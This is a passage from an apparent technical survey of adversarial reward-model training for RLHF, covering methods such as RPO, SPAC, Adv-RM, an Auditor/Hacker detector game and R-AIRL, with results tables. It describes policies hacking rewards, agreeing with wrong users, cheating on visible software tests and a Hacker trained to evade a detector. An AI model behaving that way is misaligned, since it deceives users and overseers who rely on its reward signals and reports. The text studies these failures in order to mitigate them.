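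The value of the game can depend on who moves first. Suppose there are only two reward models, which fit the comparisons equally well. One scores *a* at 1 and *b* at 0, and the other does the reverse. Both score the baseline at 0, and there is no KL penalty. If the policy moves first, its best choice is to answer *a* and *b* equally often, which guarantees a score gap of 0.5 over the baseline. If the reward model moves first, it must be one of the two, and the policy then always gives the answer it favours. The gap appears to be 1, but it is 0 if the other reward model is correct. Adding the average of the two reward models, which scores both answers at 0.5, makes the value 0.5 in either order.

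A neural network generally can't compute the exact average of the scores from two networks of its own size. That may take a network twice as large, and averaging the two networks' weights gives a different function. In RPO, the available reward models are those implied by some policy network. The average of two implied rewards corresponds to a policy proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_1(y\mid x)\,\pi_2(y\mid x)}$, which the language model may be unable to represent with any setting of its weights.

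Large networks may approximate such averages well enough for the difference to be small, but nobody has shown this for the models in these experiments. Without the convexity condition, RPO still corresponds to a game in which the reward model moves first, but the guarantee for the policy-first game no longer applies.

### Repeating the substitution in rounds

*Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (SPAC), by Ji and colleagues, keeps the policy as the leader and so avoids the exchange. In round $t$, the reward model, called the critic, minimises the current policy's score gap plus $\lambda$ times the preference loss. The policy then moves towards higher scores by the rule $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t\,e^{r_t/\tau}$, where a larger $\tau$ means a smaller step. Ji and colleagues prove that the mixture of policies from all rounds approaches the best policy that the data cover. They assume that the critic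 finds its best reply in each round, but they do not need the set of critics to be convex.

This update rule has the same form as the solution to the KL-penalised problem, so the critic's score can again be written in terms of the policy, as $\tau\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ plus a constant for each prompt. Each round then minimises a single loss:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \tau\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;\pi_t)$$

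SPAC's DPO loss measures changes from the latest policy $\pi_t$ instead of the original one. Unlike RPO, SPAC draws new samples from the policy in every round and directly lowers their probability. Developers don't have to store a separate critic or balance the learning speeds of two models trained together.

Ji and colleagues tested SPAC on the Mistral starting model from the Zephyr experiments, splitting about 60,000 preference pairs across three rounds. The table shows average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning, is the special case with $\lambda = 0$, which trains the policy to imitate the preferred responses and ignores the comparisons.

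| Method | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 62.68 | 62.34 | 60.57 |
| SPAC | 63.05 | 64.35 | 64.47 |

The starting model scored 60.10 and ordinary DPO scored 61.95. The contrast with SPIN suggests that the human-style comparisons, which GPT-4 supplied here, matter more as training continues. Nearly three quarters of SPAC's final lead over DPO came from two of the six tests, one on truthfulness and one on grade-school maths. All the runs used one random seed, and none of the tests measured whether people preferred the responses.

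The DPO baseline also kept the same reference policy throughout, while SPAC replaced it in every round. Ackermann and colleagues found that updating the reference policy was enough to improve PPO, so a fair comparison would run DPO for three rounds and update its reference policy each round. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the adversarial term contributed.

SPAC's guarantee is also far from its practical use. The bound contains the term $R\sqrt{c/T}$, where $c$ is the KL divergence of the best policy from the initial one and $T$ is the number of rounds. With three rounds and a divergence of 12, this term equals $2R$, the largest possible shortfall when scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. In the theorem, $\lambda$ is also proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. Ji and colleagues found that such large values could make training unstable, so they applied the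 log-sigmoid function to the score gap and used a $\lambda$ as small as 1.

### The same term with the opposite sign

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) arrived at essentially the same loss as RPO at about the same time. It starts from the reward model and considers the value a policy could achieve if the model's scores were right. With fixed data, it penalises reward models for which this value is high, because the high value may come from errors in the scores. To make the values comparable, it requires the baseline's average score to be zero, which has the same effect as subtracting that average.

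If the developer can collect new comparisons, they reverse the sign and favour reward models that predict a high value. The policy then tries responses that might be excellent, and the next labels correct the reward model if they are not. The final loss now pushes the policy away from the baseline responses, whereas with fixed data it pushes the policy towards them. A developer who switches to collecting labels should therefore reconsider the imitation loss, because it discourages the exploration that makes new labels useful.

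The choice of baseline also affects which behavior the imitation loss preserves. If the baseline is the reference policy, the loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ plus a constant. This is the reverse of the usual KL penalty. It becomes large when the policy stops giving responses that the reference policy often gives, whereas the usual penalty becomes large when the policy often gives responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

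Cen and colleagues prove their guarantees only for rewards that are linear in known features. In simulations with ten possible responses, averaged over 50 runs, their fixed-data method came closer to the best policy than ordinary reward fitting did. They also report strong results for three language models on multiple-choice science questions, where they paired each correct answer with every incorrect one. Because these comparisons include every answer option, the task hardly tests how a policy handles responses missing from the data.

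### Methods that keep a separate critic

Jia's method keeps an explicit reward model and collects new comparisons as the policy changes. Each comparison pairs a response from the latest policy with one from an "enhancer" policy, which is meant to produce responses that differ from the latest policy's in ways earlier comparisons have not tested. GPT-4 labels each pair. The method then trains the policy to beat its previous version under the least favourable reward model in Zhan and colleagues' confidence set. In practice, Jia replaces the set with a penalty and alternates gradient updates between the policy and the reward model.

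The experiments ran for 300 episodes with 32 pairs each, or 9,600 comparisons. The table shows average accuracy on five knowledge, reasoning and maths benchmarks. Online PPO also collected new comparisons and refitted its reward model, but without a game.

| Starting model | Fine-tuned only | DPO | Online PPO | Jia's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 48.4% | 49.7% | 49.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 63.6% | 65.9% | 67.6% | 71.8% |

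Jia also tested versions of the method with one part removed. Keeping the enhancer but fitting the reward model in the ordinary way lowered accuracy more than removing the enhancer did. This suggests that the adversarial update contributes something beyond the new labels, and it is some of the most useful evidence for the game itself. But the gap is surprisingly large given that the other methods barely improved LLaMA2-7B, and it needs independent replication.

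Jia's theory assumes a linear reward model. The experiments come close to this by training only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model. The number of comparisons needed for an average error of $\epsilon$ grows with $d^2/\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 features, so $d^2$ is about 17 million before any constants, while the experiment used 9,600 comparisons.

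Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid confidence sets in control problems, where each action changes the situation that follows. Their method, APPO, first fits an ordinary reward model $\hat r$ and then penalises the adversary for departing from it:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\big(r(\tau_0) - r(\tau_1)\big) - \big(\hat r(\tau_0) - \hat r(\tau_1)\big)\big|\Big]$$

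Here $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ are recorded sequences of actions. The penalty needs no labels, so it can use far more recordings than people have compared. Kang and Oh argue that just adding the preference loss would not give a guarantee, because the right multiplier would be missing. This is consistent with the theorems behind RPO and SPAC, in which the weight depends on the amount of data.

APPO also removes the explicit reward model, but replaces it with a value function that predicts the total reward after each action. The value function keeps changing in response to the policy, so the adversary remains a separate network. APPO's guarantee requires the recordings to cover whole sequences of actions, not just individual steps. Halving the permitted error multiplies the unlabelled data APPO requires by up to 16. For the method of Zhan and colleagues the factor is 4, but that method is much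 harder to compute.

Kang and Oh tested APPO on eight simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 or 1,000 comparisons each. Its average success rate was 55%, compared with 50% for a standard method using the same fitted reward model, but results varied widely by task. With 500 comparisons, APPO succeeded 64% of the time at pressing a button behind a wall, which the standard method almost always failed to do, but only 27% of the time at a sweeping task, compared with 87% for the standard method. These results show that the approach can work with neural networks, but they are little evidence of how it would perform with language models.

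### What disappears with the reward model

RPO trains only on responses already in the data. Raising the probability of preferred responses must lower the probability of others, but the loss does not specify which ones. In the three-response example, the exact solution removes *c*. A language model has far too many possible responses for training to reach such a solution. If the model begins to favour a bad response outside the data, no term in the loss refers to that response. SPAC can sample the response and lower its probability. A developer with an explicit reward model can also train that model to score the response lower, as *Adversarial Preference Optimization* does.

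The developer also loses a reward score that can be checked independently of the policy. A policy trained with RPO implies a reward of $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is high for any response that training has made more likely. If the policy has learned to favour a bad response, the implied reward for that response is therefore too high as well. A separate reward model can also be wrong, but developers can test it on new comparisons before using it, or use it to train a different policy.

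Training with a reward model also makes more use of new labels. In Jia's experiments, each batch of 32 comparisons updated a reward model that could then score any number of new samples. With RPO, the policy would have to learn directly from the 32 labelled pairs.

There is limited evidence on whether these losses matter in practice. In the summarization tests described earlier, PET's policy beat one trained with RPO but only tied with plain DPO. This suggests that the imitation loss may have hurt performance on that task, in contrast to the Zephyr results. PET's reward model was frozen during policy training, so these tests do not show whether updating a reward model on fresh samples helps. Testing that would require long training runs with RPO and with a continually updated reward model, both starting from the same policy and preference comparisons, with a gold reward measured throughout.

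## Training a separate policy to find overrated responses

PET corrects a reward model only on responses that the base policy generates. Developers can search more widely by training a second language model, the *adversary*, to produce responses that the reward model overrates. They retrain the reward model on those responses before training the policy they intend to use.

The idea predates RLHF for language models. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues pointed out that a learning system can exploit any flaw in its reward function, which is static and cannot respond. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that looks for situations that the system rates highly but a human would rate low. They did not test this, and paying people to label every candidate would be expensive. In April 2025, Bukharin and colleagues published Adv-RM, a method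 that replaces the human with a second reward model.

### How Adv-RM works

Let $r_1$ be the reward model under attack and $r_2$ the second reward model, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The adversary starts as a copy of the reference policy and trains by reinforcement learning on this reward:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - 25 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

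The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $r_1$ gives the reference policy's responses to the prompt, and $\lambda$ is 8, 10 or 12. (The paper lists the constant as −25 but also subtracts it in the formula, so one of the signs must be a slip.)

With $\lambda = 10$ and a threshold of 0, a response that scores 1 under the target and −2 under the second reward model gives the adversary a reward of 21. A response that scores 3 and −1 gives it 13, even though the target scores that response higher. The adversary therefore learns to write responses that the second reward model scores as low as possible while the target still scores them above average.

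Bukharin and colleagues keep a response only if it passes the threshold and its value of $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the reference policy's responses. Each response they keep becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair. The preferred response is one from the reference policy that the target scores above average for that prompt. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch. They then attack the new reward model in a second round and add more pairs. After two rounds, the attack no longer works.

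In min-max terms, the baseline responses are good samples from the reference policy, and the adversary stands in for the policy. However, the adversary maximises a measure of how wrong the reward model is, rather than the score that the reward model is trained to lower. This measure only makes sense if the second reward model is right about the adversary's responses.

### Why disagreement can serve as a label

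Bukharin and colleagues compared the disagreement between two reward models with a gold reward. On ordinary samples from the reference policy, the two had almost no correlation (−0.05). On the adversary's samples, the correlation was −0.70, so greater disagreement usually meant a worse response.

Extending Gao and colleagues' model of a score as true quality plus normally distributed noise to two reward models explains the difference. Let quality $q$ and the two reward models' errors be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The difference $r_1 - r_2$ is then just the difference between the two errors and carries no information about quality. The best estimate of quality uses the sum:

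$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r_1, r_2] = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{3}$$

Scores of 1 and −5 give an estimate of −1.33, and scores of 5 and −1 give +1.33, although the two reward models disagree by 6 points in both cases. Disagreement indicates poor quality only when $r_1$ is roughly constant, because a large disagreement must then come from a low $r_2$. The adversary's samples meet this condition, since the target scored them about as highly as ordinary samples.

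The attack depends heavily on the weight given to the second reward model. In a test with simulated human preferences, it succeeded on 93% of training prompts with unequal weights and on 16% with equal ones. With equal weights, the adversary can gain as much by raising the first model's score as by lowering the second's, so it may settle on responses that both models score highly, but to different degrees. The attack never succeeded without the threshold, and it succeeded on 73% of prompts without the final filter.

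Ensembles are commonly used to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the reward throughout policy training. The weak correlation on ordinary samples is also an argument against this practice, because the penalty is mostly noise when most responses are ordinary.

### Attacks on leading reward models

In the simulated setting, a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia supplied the gold reward and labelled all the comparisons. The two proxy reward models had 8 billion parameters each and were trained on those labels in different orders. Under the strict criterion, an attack succeeded if the proxy scored the response above average and the gold reward was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. With the most promising of four attempts selected for each prompt, the adversary succeeded on all 128 test prompts.

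For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary policy on the proxy reward for three times the length that gave the best quality. Only 1.3% of its responses met the strict criterion. Most were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The adversary is much better at finding severe errors, but an ordinary policy may not exploit the same ones, so high attack success does not show that fixing them will help.

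The researchers then attacked three of the best reward models publicly available at the time. Four annotators judged about 50 pairs of responses per method without knowing which method had produced each response. In each pair, the reward model had scored the adversary's response higher, and the table shows how often each judge considered that response worse.

| Reward model under attack | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
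|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

A perfect result on 50 pairs is compatible with a true rate as low as 94%, but the human judgements still confirm that the method works outside the simulation. The same reward models overrated responses from overoptimized ordinary policies in only 18% to 24% of pairs. The reward models had different weaknesses, and attacks on one rarely worked on another.

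Llama 405B confirmed far fewer of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model than people did. Both models belong to Meta's Llama 3 family, so they may share some weaknesses. A developer who used Llama 405B to check the new pairs would have thrown out many valid ones.

### Policy training after the repair

In the simulated setting, policies trained with the repaired reward model reached a slightly higher gold reward than those trained with an ordinary one. The larger benefit came later in training, when their gold reward stayed near its peak instead of falling. With real human preferences and language models as judges, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model.

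A developer who could stop ordinary training at the right moment would therefore gain little from Adv-RM. In practice that moment is hard to identify, and Adv-RM makes the timing less critical. It uses about three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

The comparison included two ensembles, one using the average score and the other subtracting a disagreement penalty from it. In the simulation, Adv-RM matched or beat both. The strongest alternative on real preferences was RRM (robust reward model training), which adds pairs in which a response to the prompt beats one written for a different prompt. Adv-RM's training was more stable, though RRM came fairly close without an adversary.

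RRM's success is surprising because the ordinary reward model ranked all of RRM's extra pairs correctly in the attack tests. Such pairs can evidently still improve a reward model, perhaps by making it rely more on whether the response addresses the prompt. The two methods add different kinds of data, so a developer could use both.

Policies did best with about 1,000 adversarial pairs, and larger numbers made them worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversary's responses are too similar to one another, so the reward model overfits to them. This explanation is plausible because reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few successful strategies, but they did not test it with a more varied adversary.

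The repair only slightly raised the reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test of how accurately reward models rank pairs of responses, from 83.29 to 83.99. The model gained 2.9 points on difficult chat prompts and lost 1.1 on ordinary ones. The overall gain means little because the researchers had also used RewardBench to choose which training checkpoint to keep. The results suggest that ranking accuracy on a fixed set of responses is a poor guide to how long a policy can safely train on a reward model.

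### Errors that both reward models share

Adv-RM cannot find a response that both reward models overrate, and the adversary's reward even discourages producing one. With $\lambda = 10$, a response that both models score at 2 gets a reward of −18, almost as low as the reward for failing the threshold. Amodei and colleagues had already warned that some bad behaviour might fool several reward functions at once.

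Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect overrating shared by every reward model. If every model overrates a response by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the response were 2 points better and rated accurately. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence about quality or additional assumptions.

They also show how agreement can mislead. For two reward models whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$,

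$$\text{variance of the average error} = \frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{2}$$

where disagreement is the mean squared distance of the scores from their average. With independent errors, both are $0.5\sigma^2$. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the average error rises to $0.9\sigma^2$ while disagreement falls to $0.1\sigma^2$. The pair looks more trustworthy just as it becomes less so.

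The second reward model should at least come from a different pretraining run than the first. In the simulated Adv-RM experiments, both reward models had the same base model and the same comparisons, which should make shared errors common. *Helping or Herding?* tested how much a separate base model helps by pretraining a language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuning five reward models from each copy. When one reward model selected the best of several responses, reward models from the same pretraining run rated its choices higher than reward models from other runs did. Reward models from different runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

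Even that may not be enough. In *Helping or Herding?*, policies trained against ensembles from different pretraining runs still drifted into formulaic answers, because every member scored those answers highly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average judgement of four language models from different developers. Training was smoother than with one judge, but the policy still found strategies that worked on all four. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging more reward models brings the policy closer to the best achievable result when their errors are unbiased, a condition that shared errors violate.

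People could supply the missing evidence by checking a sample of the responses that both reward models score highly. This is close to the original 2016 proposal, and it would require less labelling than checking everything the adversary generates. Bukharin and colleagues used human judgements to evaluate their attacks but not to choose the training pairs.

### Labels that need no second reward model

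Some methods avoid the shared blind spot by changing a response so that the correct label is known in advance. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator turns a correct reasoning step into an incorrect one and tries to make a reward model that checks individual steps accept it. The winner depends on whether the step is actually valid, so the method suits mathematics better than open-ended writing.

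Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, start from responses that people have already labelled. They use the reward model's scores to guide the generation of variants that should keep the original label but are scored wrongly. For example, a variant of a preferred response should still be good even though the reward model gives it a low score. Fine-tuning on a small number of these variants improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average on two preference datasets, without a separately trained adversary. The labels are reliable only to the extent that the variants keep their original quality.

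Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, use an even simpler rule: damaging a response should never raise its score. If $y'$ is a damaged copy of $y$, their training adds a penalty proportional to

$$\max\{0,\ r(x,y') - r(x,y)\}^2$$

The penalty is zero when the damaged copy scores lower than the original, so it does not force the reward model to exaggerate the difference. The method combines three kinds of damage: random edits to characters and words, token swaps chosen using the reward model's gradients, and inserted unrelated sentences. It also trains the reward model to rank pairs correctly when its numerical representation of the text is slightly perturbed.

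The next table compares an ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model with one that had this combined training. In the first three rows, an attack succeeds if it makes a rejected response outscore the preferred one within 512 edits. The average number of edits is in brackets, with failures counted as 512. In the last row, an attack succeeds if inserting a sentence raises a good response's score.

| Attack | Ordinary reward model | After combined training |
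|---|---|---|
| Random character and word edits | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Plausible swaps proposed by a language model | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |
| Inserted sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The combined training offers much less protection against the plausible swaps in the third row, which it did not include. Protection against one kind of attack often failed to carry over to others, so Tamber and colleagues recommend combining several. They also found that a small search budget makes a defence look stronger than it is. This may also explain why Adv-RM's adversary failed after two rounds, and a longer or differently designed search might still have found errors.

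They then trained some 8-billion-parameter policies with the combined reward model and others with the ordinary one. The combined-model policies drifted less from the reference policy, as measured by KL divergence per token. Google's Gemini 3 Flash compared the responses on 1,774 prompts, and the table shows how the combined-model policies did against the ordinary ones.

| Strength of adversarial training | KL weight | Wins | Ties | Losses |
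|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

If a tie counts as half a win, the advantage is only 2 to 3.5 points above an even split, but it is statistically significant in all four cases. The high-strength reward model produced better policies than the ordinary one even though it predicted held-out preferences slightly less accurately. Adv-RM's benefit also did not show up in ordinary accuracy.

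These runs probably did not reach severe overoptimization. With the ordinary reward model, the lighter KL penalty gave a better policy than the heavier one, so the extra drift showed no sign of doing harm. The experiment shows that a more robust reward model can give a somewhat better policy with less drift, but it does not test whether the reward model would remain reliable in a much longer run.

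### Leaving the reward model frozen and gating its scores

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) keep the reward model fixed and train a detector, the Auditor, to judge when its scores can be trusted. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good. They also train an adversary, the Hacker, to earn a high reward without being flagged by the Auditor.

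The Auditor learns from human-preferred responses as good examples and selected Hacker outputs as bad ones. A high score alone doesn't prove exploitation, so a Hacker output is selected only if it scores above the preferred response and its activations differ from those of the rejected response in a direction that doesn't match the change from rejected to preferred.

After this game, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train the real policy on a gated reward:

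$$r_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = r(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

Here $A$ is the Auditor's probability and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. At $\gamma = 2$, a response keeps 81% of its reward when $A = 0.9$ and 4% when $A = 0.2$.

Multiplying the reward only makes sense if it is positive. If a suspicious response scored −2, the same gate would raise its reward to −0.08, above that of a trusted response scoring −1. The zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward model is arbitrary, so a developer would have to rescale the scores first. High scores in the paper are typically around 0.9, which suggests that Beigi and colleagues did so.

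The experiments covered three known problems: agreeing with users who are wrong, writing needlessly long summaries, and passing visible software tests without solving the task. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. The row "Retrained reward model" shows the results of using the Hacker's outputs as new preference data instead of training an Auditor.

| Method | Wrongly agrees with user | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | Cheats on software tests |
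|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Reward model ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the unwanted behaviour and kept nearly all of PPO's gain in helpfulness. On all three problems, Adv-RM did worse than retraining on the Hacker's outputs. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to biases that its two reward models share because they were trained on the same data. For example, any reward model trained on comparisons in which people preferred agreement may give high scores to responses that wrongly agree with a user.

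The Auditor's lead over the retrained reward model more likely comes from having better information than from acting continuously. The Auditor reads thousands of internal activations that the reward model reduces to a single score, and the researchers checked its good examples against task-specific measures of quality. They attribute its lead to retraining being a one-time fix while the Auditor acts continuously, but both are frozen while the policy trains, and both check every response. A fairer test would give the retrained reward model the same verified examples.

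The Auditor misses bad habits that people's comparisons reward, because exploiting them moves the activations in the expected direction and looks genuine. An Auditor trained on wrongful agreement also detected excessive length fairly well, and vice versa, but neither was much better than chance at detecting cheating on software tests. A developer would therefore need to anticipate at least the broad type of problem.

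### How long a repair lasts

A policy can still find new errors in a repaired reward model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested this in clinical counselling. They had already trained a policy on a reward model and catalogued the habits it exploited, such as opening most replies with the same word. From this catalogue they built about 15,000 new pairs, in which a high-scoring response with none of the habits was preferred to one with any of them. They retrained the reward model on these pairs and about 30,000 original comparisons, then repeated the process.

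The new policy's score on an outside benchmark rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing, just as before. Most of the habits it exploited were new. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as the original on held-out comparisons (78.6% against 78.5%). The reward model was retrained only once, on one task, whereas Adv-RM used two rounds and an adversary that searched for severe errors. But the retraining used fifteen times as many pairs as one round of Adv-RM, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the failure.

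Baldo and colleagues had more success correcting the reward during policy training. Every five steps, a language model reads a sample of the policy's responses and can write a penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to favour. A second language model applies the active penalties to every response. With the original reward model, the final policy scored 3.80 on the counselling benchmark, compared with 3.37 without penalties, and the best checkpoint scored 3.92, compared with 3.69. Training with penalties also beat training without them when both used the retrained reward model. That reward model had been trained on the same kind of judgements about earlier habits, but these didn't cover habits that appeared after retraining.

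## Updating the reward model against expert demonstrations

Correcting a reward model throughout policy training requires labeling the policy's new responses. Expert demonstrations make this possible without human comparisons, because each response is labeled by its source, either the expert or the policy. The reward model learns to tell the two apart, and the policy receives reward when the reward model classifies its response as the expert's. The approach comes from generative adversarial imitation learning, a 2016 method for control problems that builds on generative adversarial networks. The 2025 survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* notes that the original method performs poorly when experts do the same task in several different ways.

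### What the reward model learns

With unlimited data, the ideal reward model depends only on how often the expert and the policy give each response, as with the golden pairs in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*. If $\pi_E$ is the expert's distribution over responses, the probability that a response is the expert's is

$$D^*(x,y) = \frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_E(y\mid x) + \pi(y\mid x)}$$

The reward model gives a response a score of 0.75 if the expert gives it three times as often as the policy, and 0.5 if both give it equally often. The main limitation of this approach is that a response the expert never gives scores 0, even if it is better than the expert's responses.

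In practice, a neural network scores responses by their features, so a response better than the expert's can still score well if it resembles the expert's. Developers can also choose which features count. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the classifier receives only the features the developer selected, so the policy can differ from the expert in other ways.

For some tasks, limiting the policy to the quality of the demonstrations does no harm. *GLARE* (2026) trains a policy to predict how meetings will continue, using a reward model that learns to rank a known good response above new samples from the policy. Because the goal is to predict what people actually say, a continuation that improved on it would be a worse forecast.

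### Letting the final answer decide the label

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to step-by-step reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, does not label solutions purely by who wrote them, because the reward model could then succeed by recognising the expert's style. One training step goes as follows:

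1. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem.
2. The expert's solution and any policy solution with the same final answer become positive examples. Policy solutions with a different answer become negative examples, along with copies of the expert's solution that contain deliberate errors, such as a flipped arithmetic sign.
3. The reward model takes three gradient steps on a mixture of new and recent examples. It learns to give each token a probability $D$ of belonging to a positive example.
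4. The method turns these probabilities into rewards, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, and averages them over each solution. The policy then makes solutions that score above the average for their problem more likely. This last step uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO.

The adversary can therefore change the score of any token, but matching answers and corrupted expert solutions keep it from relying on style alone. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter policy on grade-school maths, removing the answer comparison cut accuracy from 56% to 31%, so a reward based only on telling expert solutions from the policy's is evidently a poor one for reasoning.

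The next table shows the percentage of test problems solved. "Imitation" means ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's solutions, and "answer key" means reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. The R-AIRL column shows results for the version that usually did best, which scores only the last token.

| Test | Policy | Imitation | R-AIRL | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
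| | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| Medicine (MedReason) | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat imitation in seven of nine cases, but only the three gains on grade-school maths clearly exceed the margins of error, about two points on each figure. Even those gains may partly be because imitation made the models worse. The published comparison leaves out the starting policies' scores, but in separate tests, *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured 74.1% on the same maths benchmark for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without further training, higher than the 7-billion-parameter model scored here after fine-tuning.

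Fanconi and colleagues say their method needs no external verifier, but when the expert's final answer is correct, comparing answers with it provides the same information as an answer key. Using that comparison directly as the reward would be simpler, and the answer-key column suggests it would also work better.

The learned reward model is more useful after training, when no expert answer is available. Using it to choose the best of 16 solutions improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school maths, accuracy rose from 85.8% to 88.8%. The largest gain, from 38.4% to 55.7%, came after a run in which scoring every token had badly damaged the policy.

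### Pairs that a rule has checked

Hong and colleagues also update the reward model during training, but they use a rule to decide which responses are correct. Their reward model takes the problem, a reference answer and the policy's response as input. After the policy writes 16 responses, they use the rule to find one whose final answer matches the reference. A language model then rewrites that response to reach a wrong answer, and the two versions form a new pair, with the original preferred and the rewrite rejected.

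Unlike the min-max game, this update trains the reward model to score the policy's own response higher. It does not lower a response's score merely because the policy produced it. The method is closer to collecting fresh labels than to playing against the policy, except that a program provides the labels.

The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks for two small policies.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
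|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Rule alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Updated reward model (Cooper) | 58.0% | 42.7% |

These averages come from the five benchmark scores. The paper reports 38.9% for the fixed reward model with Qwen, which doesn't match the scores beside it, so the collapse was worse than the paper's summary suggests.

The fixed reward model failed even though it had access to the correct answer and had judged 89% of responses correctly in a separate test. Around step 120, its scores rose to nearly 1 while the policy's accuracy fell. Just before then, the policy had reached about 58% on one benchmark, the same as Cooper's final score there. As with Adv-RM, updating the reward model mainly allowed training to continue safely.

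The rule alone scored half a point below Cooper for both policies. Cooper's advantage should be larger where a rule misses many correct answers. In the researchers' check, about 96% of the responses the rule accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones. The rule is therefore a good source of preferred responses but a weaker check on rejected ones, since 28% of the responses it rejected in that test were correct. The deliberate rewriting probably keeps this error rate lower in training.

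### Comparing the policy's answer with the expert's

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, drop the rule and let a language model compare the two answers. In their method, RARO, one model plays both the policy and the *critic*, which takes the place of the reward model. A training step has three parts:

1. The policy reasons about each question and writes 16 answers.
2. The critic receives the expert's answer and one of the policy's, reasons about them, and either names the expert's answer or declares a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks the wrong answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
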